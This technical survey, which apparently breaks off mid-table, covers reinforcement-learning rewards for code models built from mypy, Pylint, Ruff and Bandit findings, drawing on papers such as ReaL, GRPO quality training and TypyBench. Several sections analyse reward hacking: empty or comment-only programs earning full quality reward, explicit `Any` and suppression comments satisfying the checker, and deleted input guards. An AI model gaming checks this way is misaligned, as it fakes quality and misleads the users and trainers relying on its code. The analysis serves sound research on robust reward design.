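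Without a reference, a penalty could depend on the operation. Mutable globals often have a safe replacement, so a trainer could penalize them heavily and exempt calls to a fixed list of C functions that have no Rust equivalent. Sim and colleagues make a similar distinction in the instructions to their translation agent. The agent replaces globals with constants, atomic integers or locked values, but may keep an unsafe function at a genuine boundary with C if it explains why in a comment. A trainer shouldn't exempt unsafe code from the penalty for the comment alone, because a model can write a convincing explanation for a pointer it never checked.

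## ReaL: training a model on mypy findings and unit tests

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReaL, a method that rewards a model for passing unit tests and for writing Python programs in which an automatic detector finds no defects. For one set of tasks the detector is mypy, which makes ReaL one of the closest published experiments to a typing penalty. Neither of the Rust systems trained with reinforcement learning had a term for unsafe code in its reward.

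The other tasks concern security, such as writing database queries that an attacker can't manipulate, and use a detector that the team built. They have little to do with types, but they show how a model responds when a detector's findings affect its reward.

### The reward

For each program that runs,

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × pass rate.

Quality is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A program that does not run, for instance because of a syntax error or exception, gets −1 instead. The paper gives no value for α, but the caption of its overview figure describes the two signals as averaged, which would make α 0.5.

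Suppose α is 0.5 and a program passes eight of ten tests, but mypy reports one error. The reward is 0.4. Fixing the two failed tests would raise it to 0.5, while fixing the mypy error would raise it to 0.9. If mypy reported five errors, fixing four of them would leave the reward at 0.4.

Yao and colleagues trained the models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes outputs more likely if they score above a learned estimate and limits the size of each update. They also subtracted a small penalty when a model drifted from its original version.

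### Results on APPS+

The tasks that use mypy as the detector come from APPS+, a filtered version of an older collection of programming problems. It has 2,038 problems for training and 519 for testing. The solutions are short, averaging 152 tokens (words or parts of words). The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Yao and colleagues also trained models on each signal alone to separate the effects of the two. The table shows the share of test problems for which a model's program passed every unit test, the share for which it had no findings, and the share for which it met both conditions.

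| Model size | Reward in training | All tests passed | No findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None (untrained) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion | None (untrained) | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| | Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| | Quality only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
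| | Combined | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | None (untrained) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Combined | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training on tests alone barely changed the share of programs without findings in the two larger models, and lowered it slightly in the smallest. This fits the earlier argument that unit tests favor neither precise nor vague types. But in the database tasks, training on tests alone was harmful, cutting the share of the largest model's programs that passed the security detector from 88% to 6%.

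With the combined reward, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 346 of 519 problems, the same number as with tests alone. The detector found nothing in 93% of those correct solutions, compared with 18% for the tests-only model. With the combined reward, the 3-billion-parameter model solved three fewer problems than with tests alone, a difference too small to mean much, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 more. Adding a mypy term to a reward therefore doesn't have to make programs less correct, at least for short programs.

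The untrained models' low quality scores probably reflect habit more than ability, because the larger models did no better than the smallest one. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised the largest model's score only to 23%. Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate maintainable solutions, raised the score to 87%, but the share of problems solved fell from 59% to 53%.

A habit like annotating functions is also easy to reinforce. About one in six of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs passed the detector before this training, so there were successful examples to reward from the start.

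### When an empty program earns more

In early experiments on PurpleLLaMA, a security dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone. The model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which received the full reward because they contain no vulnerabilities, so they added unit tests to the reward. *PurpCode*, another recipe for training models to write secure code, also uses several rewards to make the model safer while keeping it useful.

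Mypy has the same weakness, since an empty file contains no function to annotate and no operation to check. If the tests call a function by name, a fully annotated function that always returns 0 also produces no findings. The smallest model's result under quality-only training looks similar. Of its 519 programs, 518 had no findings, but only 23 passed their tests. The paper doesn't describe these programs, so they may have been wrong in less obvious ways.

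The two larger models did not collapse like this, although an empty program would have earned them the maximum reward too. They learned to satisfy mypy and still solved nearly as many problems as before. This may be because they could already write annotated, working programs often enough for training to reinforce those first. The penalty for drifting from the original model may also have helped.

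Combining the two signals makes the empty program less attractive but doesn't always make it a bad choice. The empty program has quality 1 and normally a pass rate of 0, so its reward is α.

| Program | Reward | If α = 0.2 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No findings, passes all tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One finding, passes all tests | 1 − α | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One finding, passes half the tests | (1 − α) / 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
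| Empty | α | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Does not run | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An empty program therefore beats a correct program with a finding when α > 1 − α, which means α > 0.5. At exactly 0.5 they tie. If the program with a finding passes only a share p of its tests, the empty one wins whenever

p < α / (1 − α).

With α at 0.5, an empty program outscores every program that has a finding and fails at least one test. A program that has a finding and passes only one of ten tests would outscore an empty one only if α were below 1/11, or about 0.09, and a weight that small would leave little reward for good types.

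The results on APPS+ roughly indicate how strong the incentive to write an empty program was at the start of training. If α was 0.5, and crashes and partly correct programs are ignored, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model would average 0.5 × 0.158 + 0.5 × 0.590 = 0.37 and the smallest untrained model 0.21, both less than the 0.5 for an empty program. Partial passes would raise these averages and crashes would lower them. After training with the combined reward, the same calculation gives 0.79 for the largest model and 0.63 for the smallest.

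So the models did better than they would have by writing nothing, but they could have got stuck writing empty programs if they had happened to produce some early in training, when those would have scored above average. The −1 for crashes adds to this risk. If a model's programs either crash or earn the full reward of 1, and α is 0.5, the model would do better by writing empty programs when more than a quarter of its attempts crash.

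As with unsafe code in Rust, multiplying by the pass rate would remove the incentive:

reward = pass rate × (1 − α + α × quality).

An empty program then earns 0, but so does any other program that passes no tests, however good its types are. Most programs that a weak model writes for hard problems would fall into this group. Yao and colleagues did not test this variant.

### Which mypy options ReaL used

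Whether a model could earn the quality reward by writing `Any` depends on mypy's settings. The paper names no options, but it does give an example of mypy's findings. A function for converting temperatures begins with

```python
def foo(T: str, from_scale: str, to_scale: str):
```

and then computes `(T * 9/5) + 32`. Mypy reports that the return type is missing, that the code divides a string by a number and, in another line, that it subtracts a number from a string.

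Mypy reports the last two errors by default. It reports the first, `no-untyped-def`, for a partly annotated function like this one under either `--disallow-untyped-defs` or `--disallow-incomplete-defs`. With only the second option, functions without any annotations would pass. Yao and colleagues seem unlikely to have used that option alone, because they list missing annotations among the defects that mypy detects, and most of the untrained models' programs failed the check.

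ReaL also lists unreachable code. Mypy can report it with `--warn-unreachable`, but strict mode leaves that flag off, so ReaL probably used more than `--strict` alone, or a separate tool for this check.

Nothing in the paper suggests that the detector penalized explicit uses of `Any`. Mypy reports them only with `--disallow-any-explicit`, which strict mode does not include, and neither the example nor the description of the checks mentions this flag. The configuration in the team's published code would show whether it was enabled.

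### How Any would satisfy the detector

If that option was off, there are at least two ways to remove all three findings from the temperature function:

```python
def foo(T: float, from_scale: str, to_scale: str) -> float | None:

def foo(T: Any, from_scale: str, to_scale: str) -> Any:
```

Only the first version gives the types of the temperature and the result, but both have quality 1 and pass the same tests. If another part of the program passes the temperature to the function as text, mypy reports an error only for the first version.

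A suppression comment would also work, unless the detector removes it. According to mypy's *Error codes*, such a comment can name the error it hides, so `# type: ignore[no-untyped-def]` hides only the error about missing annotations. A model could also avoid that error by writing its whole program outside functions, where the option has nothing to check.

The check for unreachable code can even make `Any` the safer choice. Consider a function that guards against bad input:

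```python
def double(x: int) -> int:
    if not isinstance(x, int):
        return 0
    return x * 2
```

Because `x` has type `int`, mypy infers that the condition is never true, and with `--warn-unreachable` it reports the line `return 0`. Changing the type of `x` to `Any` removes the finding, as does deleting the guard or replacing `return 0` with a statement that raises an exception, since mypy exempts such statements from the warning. If the tests contain only valid input, a model would get the same reward for any of these edits.

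In the security tasks, the simplest repair is often the right one. Yao and colleagues describe how the smallest model's solution to one database problem changed during training. At first it pasted the user's input directly into the query, which allows an attacker to insert commands. Later it passed the input separately from the query, which satisfies the detector and prevents the attack, but it still used AND where the task required OR. The final version corrected that error. The quality reward also leveled off earlier than the test reward. For types, this would be less reassuring, because `Any` satisfies the detector without preventing mistakes.

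The models trained on APPS+ may not have used `Any` much. The problems are algorithmic exercises, where most values are probably numbers, strings and lists, and precise types for these are short and familiar. After combined training, mypy still reported findings in 40 of the largest model's 519 programs. It would probably have reported fewer if the model had written `Any` in every annotation, although some findings, such as those about an empty list whose element type mypy can't infer, don't depend on function annotations.

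These 40 programs also limit how much more reward the model could have gained by using `Any`. With α at 0.5, removing every remaining finding would have raised the average reward by 0.5 × 0.077, or about 0.04. The incentive to use `Any` was larger early in training, when most programs had findings, and it would be larger in projects with complicated types, where precise annotations fail more often.

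### Testing with the detector used in training

Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same detector that supplied the reward. The test problems were new, so the high scores show that the models learned a general way to satisfy mypy, not just solutions to particular problems. But if the detector accepts explicit `Any`, it gives a program full of `Any` the same score as one full of precise types. A model could therefore score 92% with either kind of program, and a larger test set would not distinguish them.

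Using the same detector for reward and evaluation also affects comparisons between training methods. In one security experiment, Yao and colleagues replaced the detector in the reward with unit tests for safety. On SecCodePLT+, the broader of the two security datasets, the largest model scored 83% on quality when trained with the detector and 47% when trained with the safety tests. This difference partly reflects training on the measure itself. The detector-trained model also produced more programs that worked correctly, 76% compared with 63%, which is better evidence for the detector because correctness was measured without it.

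For a related reason, OpenAI trains one code reviewer to supply rewards and a separate one for people to use. It says a model that over-optimizes for the reward may learn overly cautious or stylized output, which makes later review less useful. For a typing reward, the simplest safeguard is a second measurement that is not used in training.

Testing this on APPS+ would not require training new models. Researchers could delete the suppression comments from the 479 programs in which the detector found nothing, then run mypy again with `--disallow-any-explicit`. If 470 still passed, explicit `Any` and suppression comments could explain very little of the improvement. If only 200 passed, most of the 479 programs would have depended on one or both of them. Researchers would need to count casts separately.

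The share of annotated parameters and return types that contain `Any` would give more detail than another pass-or-fail test. The supervised model is the natural comparison, since both models annotate most of their functions. The untrained model would be a poor baseline for mypy's expression count, because that count skips unannotated functions.

These counts would still miss types that are precise but wrong or needlessly wide, such as `object` for a value that is always a number. Planting bugs would test the types more directly. A script could change each correct program so that one call passes a string where the function needs a number, and record how often mypy reports the mistake. Mypy should report most of these bugs when the types are precise and miss them when the types are `Any`. The score would measure how well the annotations help mypy catch mistakes, and a model could not raise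 it just by filling in every annotation.

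## A severity-weighted quality score in GRPO training

ReaL scores quality as either 1 or 0. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a graded score instead. Their library, codequal_analyzer, computes this score from mypy, Pylint, the security checker Bandit, a search for unused code and several checks of their own, such as one for infinite loops. Mypy covers inconsistent types, missing annotations, and arguments or return values of the wrong type, but none of the listed checks covers an explicit `Any`.

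### From findings to a reward

Each finding has a severity, and each severity has a weight: 0.5 for info, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the sum of the weights of all findings, then

quality = 1 / (1 + W).

One medium finding cuts quality from 1 to 0.29, and five cut it to 0.07. Fixing four of the five raises quality by 0.21, and fixing the last one raises it by another 0.71. The score gives partial credit, but a program gets most of the reward only if it has no findings. The score also ignores program length, so a long program scores lower than a short one with the same density of findings. That may be one reason training with this score led to shorter code.

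The full reward is

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality.

The format score checks that the answer contains one complete block of code, and the correctness score is the share of unit tests passed. A correct program with one medium-severity finding scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.64. A program that fails every test but has no findings scores 0.70, which is more than any correct program with W above 1.5. Two low-severity findings are enough to raise W above that threshold.

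These figures assume that all findings go into one sum, but the paper also describes the quality reward as the library's "average score" without explaining what is averaged. The library sorts its checks into four groups: maintainability, security, performance and reliability. If it scores each group separately and averages the four, one medium finding leaves quality at (0.29 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.82. The correct program then gets a reward of 0.91, well above the failing program's reward.

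The reported results fit this second reading better. One program in the paper, from a model trained without the quality reward, has an unused import, no docstring and no annotations. Even at the lowest severity, these three findings would give a quality score of 0.40 with a single sum, but about 0.79 with an average over groups. Models trained without that reward averaged 0.77 to 0.86. The difference matters for types, which belong to the reliability group. Type errors could lower a program's reward by almost 0.5 with a single sum, but by at most 0.125 with an average over groups.

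### Results for three small models

Robeyns and Aitchison trained on 200 Python problems written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each problem included flawed starting code to improve. They chose this format because the short algorithmic exercises in standard benchmarks had too few quality problems for the checks to detect. The controls were trained the same way but without the quality reward.

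| Model | Quality: control → with quality reward | Correctness: control → with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Quality rose in all three models, but OLMo lost more than a quarter of its correctness. Together, these two changes raised OLMo's reward, because the fall in correctness subtracted 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026 while the rise in quality added 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037. With one figure per model, the fall could be partly due to chance, but these weights make such a result more likely. The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, which is true only of the two larger models.

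The paper also reports large gains in total reward, but it seems to calculate the control totals with a different formula. For OLMo's control, the correctness and quality terms alone add up to 0.49, more than the reported total of 0.41, so the control totals probably leave out the quality term.

### What the human comparison says about types

To check for reward gaming, Robeyns and Aitchison showed expert programmers pairs of solutions, one from the Qwen model trained with the quality reward and one from its control. The programmers picked the solution they thought was higher quality, without knowing which model it came from. They chose the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval: 71.6% to 84.3%).

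This preference is good evidence that the score rewarded something programmers value. It is much weaker evidence about types, because the solutions also differed in length, unused imports and structure, any of which could explain it. The comparison also left out OLMo, the one model whose correctness fell.

The paper includes four pairs of solutions from the Qwen models. Only two of the eight programs have type annotations, both from the quality-trained model. One of these is annotated as returning an `int`, but it returns the string `"Overflow"` when a product gets too large. Mypy reports this mistake by default. The control's version also returns that string, but mypy doesn't check its body because it has no annotations. A programmer glancing at the pair could easily prefer the annotated version without noticing the error.

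Two further experiments would isolate the effect of types. Researchers could delete the annotations from both solutions in each pair and repeat the comparison to see how much of the preference remains. They could also train a model with mypy removed from the quality score.

### Four ways to combine the scores

The failing program gets a high reward because the scores are added together, so a high quality score can make up for failed tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* finds that fixed weighted sums are common in this field and advises against letting a secondary score offset failed execution.

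The table compares addition with three alternatives. In the formulas, c is correctness and q is quality, calculated with all findings in one sum. Every program has the correct format. In the last row, the starting code has two medium-severity findings, so its quality is 0.17.

| Method | Formula | Correct, one medium finding | No findings, passes half the tests | No findings, fails every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
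| Added | 0.2 + 0.3c + 0.5q | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Multiplied | 0.2 + c × (0.3 + 0.5q) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Granted only if all tests pass | 0.2 + 0.3c, plus 0.5q if c = 1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Change from the starting code | 0.2 + 0.3c + 0.5 × (q − 0.17) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Multiplying the scores and granting the quality reward only after all tests pass both prioritize correctness. Multiplication still gives some credit for good types to a program that passes half its tests, while the conditional reward gives none. The conditional reward therefore protects correctness better but makes the typing signal sparser, and a weak model such as OLMo would seldom receive it. A trainer could lower the threshold to, for example, 80% of the tests.

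*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that changing reward weights is often a poor substitute for making a reward conditional. When one goal is much easier than another, a model tends to maximize the easy one whatever the weights. In experiments on math problems with a limit on answer length, models did better on the prioritized goal with a conditional reward than with a larger weight. Annotating a function is probably easier than solving the problem, so a model could maximize its type score in the same way.

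A condition doesn't fully protect correctness, because it applies to single programs while training maximizes the average reward. Suppose a model's programs pass 90% of the time with one medium finding but only 70% of the time with none, because the model sometimes breaks working code while satisfying the checker. A passing program earns 0.44 with the finding and 0.80 without it. Ignoring format and partial passes, the average rewards are 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.40 and 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56, so training would favor the clean programs and the pass rate would fall by 20 percentage points. If the weight on quality were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the averages would be 0.28 and 0.25, and training would favor the programs with a finding, which pass more often.

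The ranking in the last row is the same as for addition, because measuring the change from the starting code subtracts the same amount from every program. Measuring the change does seem fair when some tasks begin with much worse code than others. A trainer who only wants to prevent decline could instead penalize programs whose quality falls below the starting code's and give no reward for improvement, which would put the correct program first.

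*RLPF* (2026) trains models to write fast code. It ranks failed programs by how far they get towards running correctly, and correct ones by how much faster they are than a baseline. A typing reward could do the same but compare type errors instead of running time.

### Scores that cancel within a group

GRPO doesn't use these rewards directly. As in the Rust example, it normalizes them within each group of samples:

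advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the three programs in the table formed a group, the added reward would give the correct program an advantage of −1.01, the one that passes half its tests +1.36, and the one that fails every test −0.35. Training would therefore discourage the only correct program most. If quality counted only when all tests pass, the correct program's advantage would be +1.33.

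GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, so any amount that all the samples share cancels out. All the samples for a prompt have the same starting code, so subtracting that code's quality score from their rewards has no effect on training. A typing score also has no effect when every sample is fully annotated or when none has any annotations.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used a security score that did not distinguish between programs in its evaluation. The reward was 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security, with the security score based on Bandit's findings. In an evaluation on 20 prompts per model, Bandit found nothing in any program, so every program got the full 0.4 for security. The models' average reward was therefore 0.40 or 0.41, although only one program passed any test.

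They trained with PPO instead of GRPO, but PPO's learned estimate of the reward can come to include the constant 0.4, so the result is much the same. The security score also gave full marks to broken code, and as few as 15% of a model's programs were valid Python. A typing score could have the same flaw if it counted programs that the type checker can't parse as free of errors.

A typing score therefore needs to vary within groups. Suppose each program has a one-in-six chance of passing a strict check, roughly the pass rate of ReaL's largest model before training. About 23% of groups of eight would then contain no passing program, and the model would learn nothing about types from a pass-or-fail score in those groups. A graded score could still rank the programs. This is the best argument for Robeyns and Aitchison's formula over a binary one.

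Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Suppose a group contains two programs, and each can earn one point for tests and one for types. If one program earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns only the types point or both points. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so earning both points gives twice the advantage of earning one.

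In ordinary GRPO, the reward component that varies most can dominate the total, so another component can have a substantial weight and still have little effect on it. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives this as a reason for using GDPO.

Normalizing the typing reward separately can exaggerate trivial differences. If half the programs in a group have a type coverage of 98% and the other half 99%, GDPO stretches that difference to the same size as the difference between passing and failing. The trainer's weights still apply afterwards, but the small size of the typing difference no longer limits its influence. Ordinary GRPO magnifies small typing differences this way only when all the programs are equally correct, and then it is useful. A small typing reward granted only after the tests pass would therefore suit ordinary GRPO well, but none of these experiments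 included that combination.

### Why reward shaping can't break a tie

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to help a model learn faster, but careless shaping can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen's (2016) slides on the theory of shaping describe an agent that was rewarded for cycling towards a goal but not penalized for cycling away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. A coding agent rewarded for each annotation it added, but not penalized for deleting one, could collect reward repeatedly by adding and deleting the same annotation.

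Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1, adding an annotation might add 0.1 to the reward and deleting it would subtract 0.1, so doing both earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that this form of shaping never changes which policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee applies to a fixed potential. A typing potential would therefore need a checker whose version and settings stay the same.

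This sounds ideal for a typing score, because it promises better guidance without harm to correctness. But the guarantee also prevents the score from doing its job. Suppose a model writes a program piece by piece, and the potential is the typing score of the code so far. The intermediate terms cancel, and the total shaping reward is

Φ(finished program) − Φ(empty program).

When γ is 1, the theorem requires the potential to be zero once the task has ended, so the last step subtracts all the shaping reward added earlier. For example, two programs might pass all their tests, one with precise types and a typing score of 1, the other full of `Any` with a score of 0.4. Shaping adds 1 to the first program's reward and 0.4 to the second's while the model writes them, then subtracts the same amounts at the end. Both programs finish with only their reward for passing the tests, so their rewards are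 equal, as they would be without shaping.

A trainer could leave out the last step and let the programs keep their typing scores. The precise program would then win, but only because the typing score has become part of the goal, which is the whole purpose of a typing penalty. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the same effect as a bias in tasks with a limited number of steps, where the total reward depends on the potential of the final state.

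*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any added reward without the potential form can change the optimal policy in some task. A reward that prefers precise types among correct programs must therefore change the objective, and the trainer has to decide how much correctness, if any, to risk for more precise types. Granting the typing score only after the tests pass keeps the change small, since the best possible program must still pass every test.

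### Rewards from Pylint and Ruff

Two studies from 2026 used linters, programs that look for common mistakes and poor style, as part of the reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* divided Pylint's score by 10 to get a reward between 0 and 1, and granted it only if the code was valid Python. The team trained four models with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems. Two of them, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which refine a whole text in repeated steps instead of writing it from left to right.

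The table shows the share of problems solved on two benchmarks when the reward consisted of Pylint's score alone or test results alone.

| Model | HumanEval: untrained | Pylint only | Tests only | LiveCodeBench: untrained | Pylint only | Tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 29.7% | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 33.4% | 33.7% | 33.6% |
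| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% | 13.4% | 15.5% | 12.3% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% | 17.4% | 18.9% | 19.9% |

The models trained on Pylint alone did not start writing empty or trivial programs, and three of the four improved slightly on HumanEval. The study concludes that Pylint's score was the better reward for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder. For Seed-Coder, the evidence for this is very weak, because a difference of 0.6 percentage points is only one of HumanEval's 164 problems. Each result also comes from one training run.

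Pylint's clearer advantage is speed. Running the tests roughly doubled the training time of the two models that write from left to right, while running Pylint took little more time than checking the syntax.

Summing rewards worked less well. DiffuCoder solved 57.3% of HumanEval when trained on the sum of format, syntax, Pylint and test rewards, less than without any training. When the team introduced the same four rewards one after another, moving on each time the model reached a threshold of 0.8, the model solved 64.6%. Trainers could introduce a typing reward in stages too, but a typing score meant to choose between correct programs should come after the tests, which were last in this schedule.

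The study measured only whether programs passed their tests, not whether the code became cleaner. It therefore shows that a linter reward can be used without ruining correctness, which is relevant to typing rewards, but it doesn't show that the reward improves quality. Pylint also checks mainly for style problems and errors, and its score is a poor measure of type precision.

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) gives the linter Ruff a much smaller role. Its reward weights unit tests at 0.7 and Ruff, syntax and similarity to a reference program's data flow at 0.1 each. If each component lies between 0 and 1, a program that fails its tests can earn at most 0.3, so it can't score higher than one that passes, which Robeyns and Aitchison's weights don't guarantee.

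After training with PPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 65.3% of the problems in the MBPP benchmark, up from 46.0%. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not train a version without the Ruff linter, so its contribution is unknown. Tests carried 70% of the weight in the reward, so most of the gain probably came from them.

The method also assigns each Ruff finding to the part of the program that caused it, so that the penalty falls on a few words instead of the whole text. This would work well for an `Any` count, since the penalty could fall on the annotation itself. It would work less well for type errors, because mypy reports an error where two types conflict, and the mistake may be in an annotation many lines earlier. If a parameter is wrongly declared as a string, mypy may report the division that uses it, and the penalty would fall on correct code.

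## TypyBench: comparing inferred types with human annotations

Mypy, Pylint and Ruff check a program on its own, so they can't show whether a type is the one a programmer would have chosen. In *TYPYBENCH*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead compare inferred types with annotations that people wrote. They delete the annotations from whole Python projects, ask a language model to restore them, and measure how close its answers are to the originals.

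### Removing and restoring the types

TypyBench contains 50 projects chosen from GitHub's trending repositories and frequently downloaded Python packages. Candidates needed at least 30 Python files, a valid mypy configuration and annotations on at least half of their functions. The team ranked them by annotation coverage, popularity, and the depth and variety of their types, and kept the top 50. A script removed the annotations and any type hints in the documentation, leaving the rest of the code unchanged.

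Dong and colleagues tested nine models, from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the repositories were too long for a model to read at once, so each model received one file at a time and wrote a stub with the missing types.

### TypeSim: partial credit for similar types

TypeSim compares two simple types by the methods and operations they support, leaving out those that all Python objects share:

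s(t, t′) = number that both types support / number that at least one supports.

This gives 0.6 for `int` and `float`, 0.06 for `int` and `str`, and 0.7 for `list` and `Sequence`, a general type that includes lists and tuples. For types with arguments, such as `list[int]`, the score is

S(T, T′) = ½ × (similarity of the outer types + average similarity of the arguments).

If only one of the types has arguments, the second term is 0. For a union, TypeSim finds the best pairing between the members of the two types, adds up the similarities and divides by the size of the larger union.

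Suppose people wrote `dict[str, list[int]]` and the model answers `dict[str, Sequence[float]]`. The calculation starts with the innermost types:

1. `list[int]` and `Sequence[float]` score ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65.
2. The dictionary keys match, so the arguments average (1 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.825.
3. The outer types match too, so the total is ½ × (1 + 0.825) = 0.91.

An exact-match test would give this answer 0. TypeSim's partial credit is reasonable here, but TypeSim also gives high scores to worse mistakes deep inside a type. The answer `dict[str, list[str]]` would still score 0.88, although strings and integers have almost nothing in common.

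Averaged over the models, exact match falls from 0.70 for simple types to 0.21 for types nested five levels deep, while TypeSim falls only from 0.73 to 0.60. Dong and colleagues see the gap between the metrics as evidence that TypeSim recognizes valid alternatives, but part of the gap exists because TypeSim gives nested types credit for matching outer layers.

### TypeCheck: errors across the repository

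The second measure, TypeCheck, is the number of mypy errors in the repository with the model's types in place. It counts five classes of error:

| Mypy's name | What mypy reports |
|---|---|
| `arg-type` | An argument that doesn't fit the parameter |
| `assignment` | A value that doesn't fit the variable |
| `attr-defined` | An attribute that the type doesn't have |
| `union-attr` | An attribute that some members of a union don't have |
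| `index` | An invalid lookup with square brackets |

Dong and colleagues mention incompatible return types as an example of a meaningful error, but the list does not include `return-value`, mypy's error code for them.

The next table gives averages per repository for six of the models. TypeSim counts a missing type as 0, so the table also shows the score for only the types the model supplied.

| Source of the types | TypeSim | TypeSim without missing types | Types missing | TypeCheck errors |
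|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | 141.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.788 | 0.893 | 12% | 127.1 |
| Grok-2 | 0.787 | 0.903 | 13% | 190.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 12% | 214.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.804 | 0.893 | 10% | 366.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.603 | 0.804 | 26% | 465.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.363 | 0.731 | 51% | 187.5 |

GPT-4o and Claude have almost the same similarity, but GPT-4o's types cause nearly three times as many errors. One likely reason is that a wrong type on a widely used function can cause an error at every call, while TypeSim counts it only once.

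Llama 3 has about half as many mypy errors as GPT-4o, probably because it left out half of the types, which gave mypy less to check.

Claude's types caused fewer errors on average than the human ones, but only because of two repositories, Gradio and GHunt. In Gradio, the human types caused 846 errors and Claude's caused 150. In GHunt, the counts were 589 and 11. Without these two repositories, the averages are about 116 errors for the human types and 129 for Claude's. Claude's types caused more errors than the human ones in 29 repositories, including Haystack, where they caused 462 and the human types caused none.

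Giving GPT-4o a whole repository at once reduced the errors in all three projects that were small enough for this, for example from 84 to 15 in gptme. Similarity rose in gptme but fell in the other two, from 0.86 to 0.60 and from 0.92 to 0.70. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble finding the right information in such a long input and writing all its answers in the correct format.

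### Using mypy to repair the types

*Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PyTIR, a system that tries to make types consistent across a repository. PyTIR maps which functions, classes and variables depend on each other. It then prompts a language model for the types of those with the fewest dependencies, and includes the answers in later prompts. The model can also identify dependencies missing from the map.

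PyTIR runs mypy after adding each annotation. If mypy reports a conflict, PyTIR removes the annotation and usually sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. If the conflict persists, PyTIR writes `Any`.

Sun and colleagues tested PyTIR with DeepSeek-V3, with and without its two main components, on recent versions of 12 TypyBench projects. The errors in this table are new mypy errors across all 12 projects, so they aren't comparable with the TypeCheck averages above.

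| Version | TypeSim | Exact match | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.81 | 0.72 | 4,186 |
| With dependencies, no repairs | 0.88 | 0.81 | 3,478 |
| With repairs, no dependencies | 0.87 | 0.81 | 659 |
| With both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 554 |

The two middle versions have nearly the same similarity, but one causes five times as many errors as the other. A reward based on TypeSim alone would slightly favor the one with more errors.

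The low error count is partly due to using mypy for both repair and evaluation. Of the 554 remaining errors, 543 are assignment errors, a class that PyTIR ignored during repairs. PyTIR still did much better than earlier tools, whose highest TypeSim was 0.70 and whose lowest error count was 2,654.

Falling back on `Any` also removes errors without adding information, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often PyTIR did so. The high similarity is some evidence that it didn't happen often, because `Any` scores 0 against a type such as `str`. But similarity wouldn't fall much if `Any` mostly replaced types that were already wrong.

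### Mistakes that contain no Any

Comparing inferred types with reference annotations can reveal types that are wrong, too wide or too narrow, even when they contain no `Any`. In this table, `Optional` means the value can also be `None`.

| People wrote | The model answers | Difference | TypeSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int` | `str` | Wrong | 0.06 |
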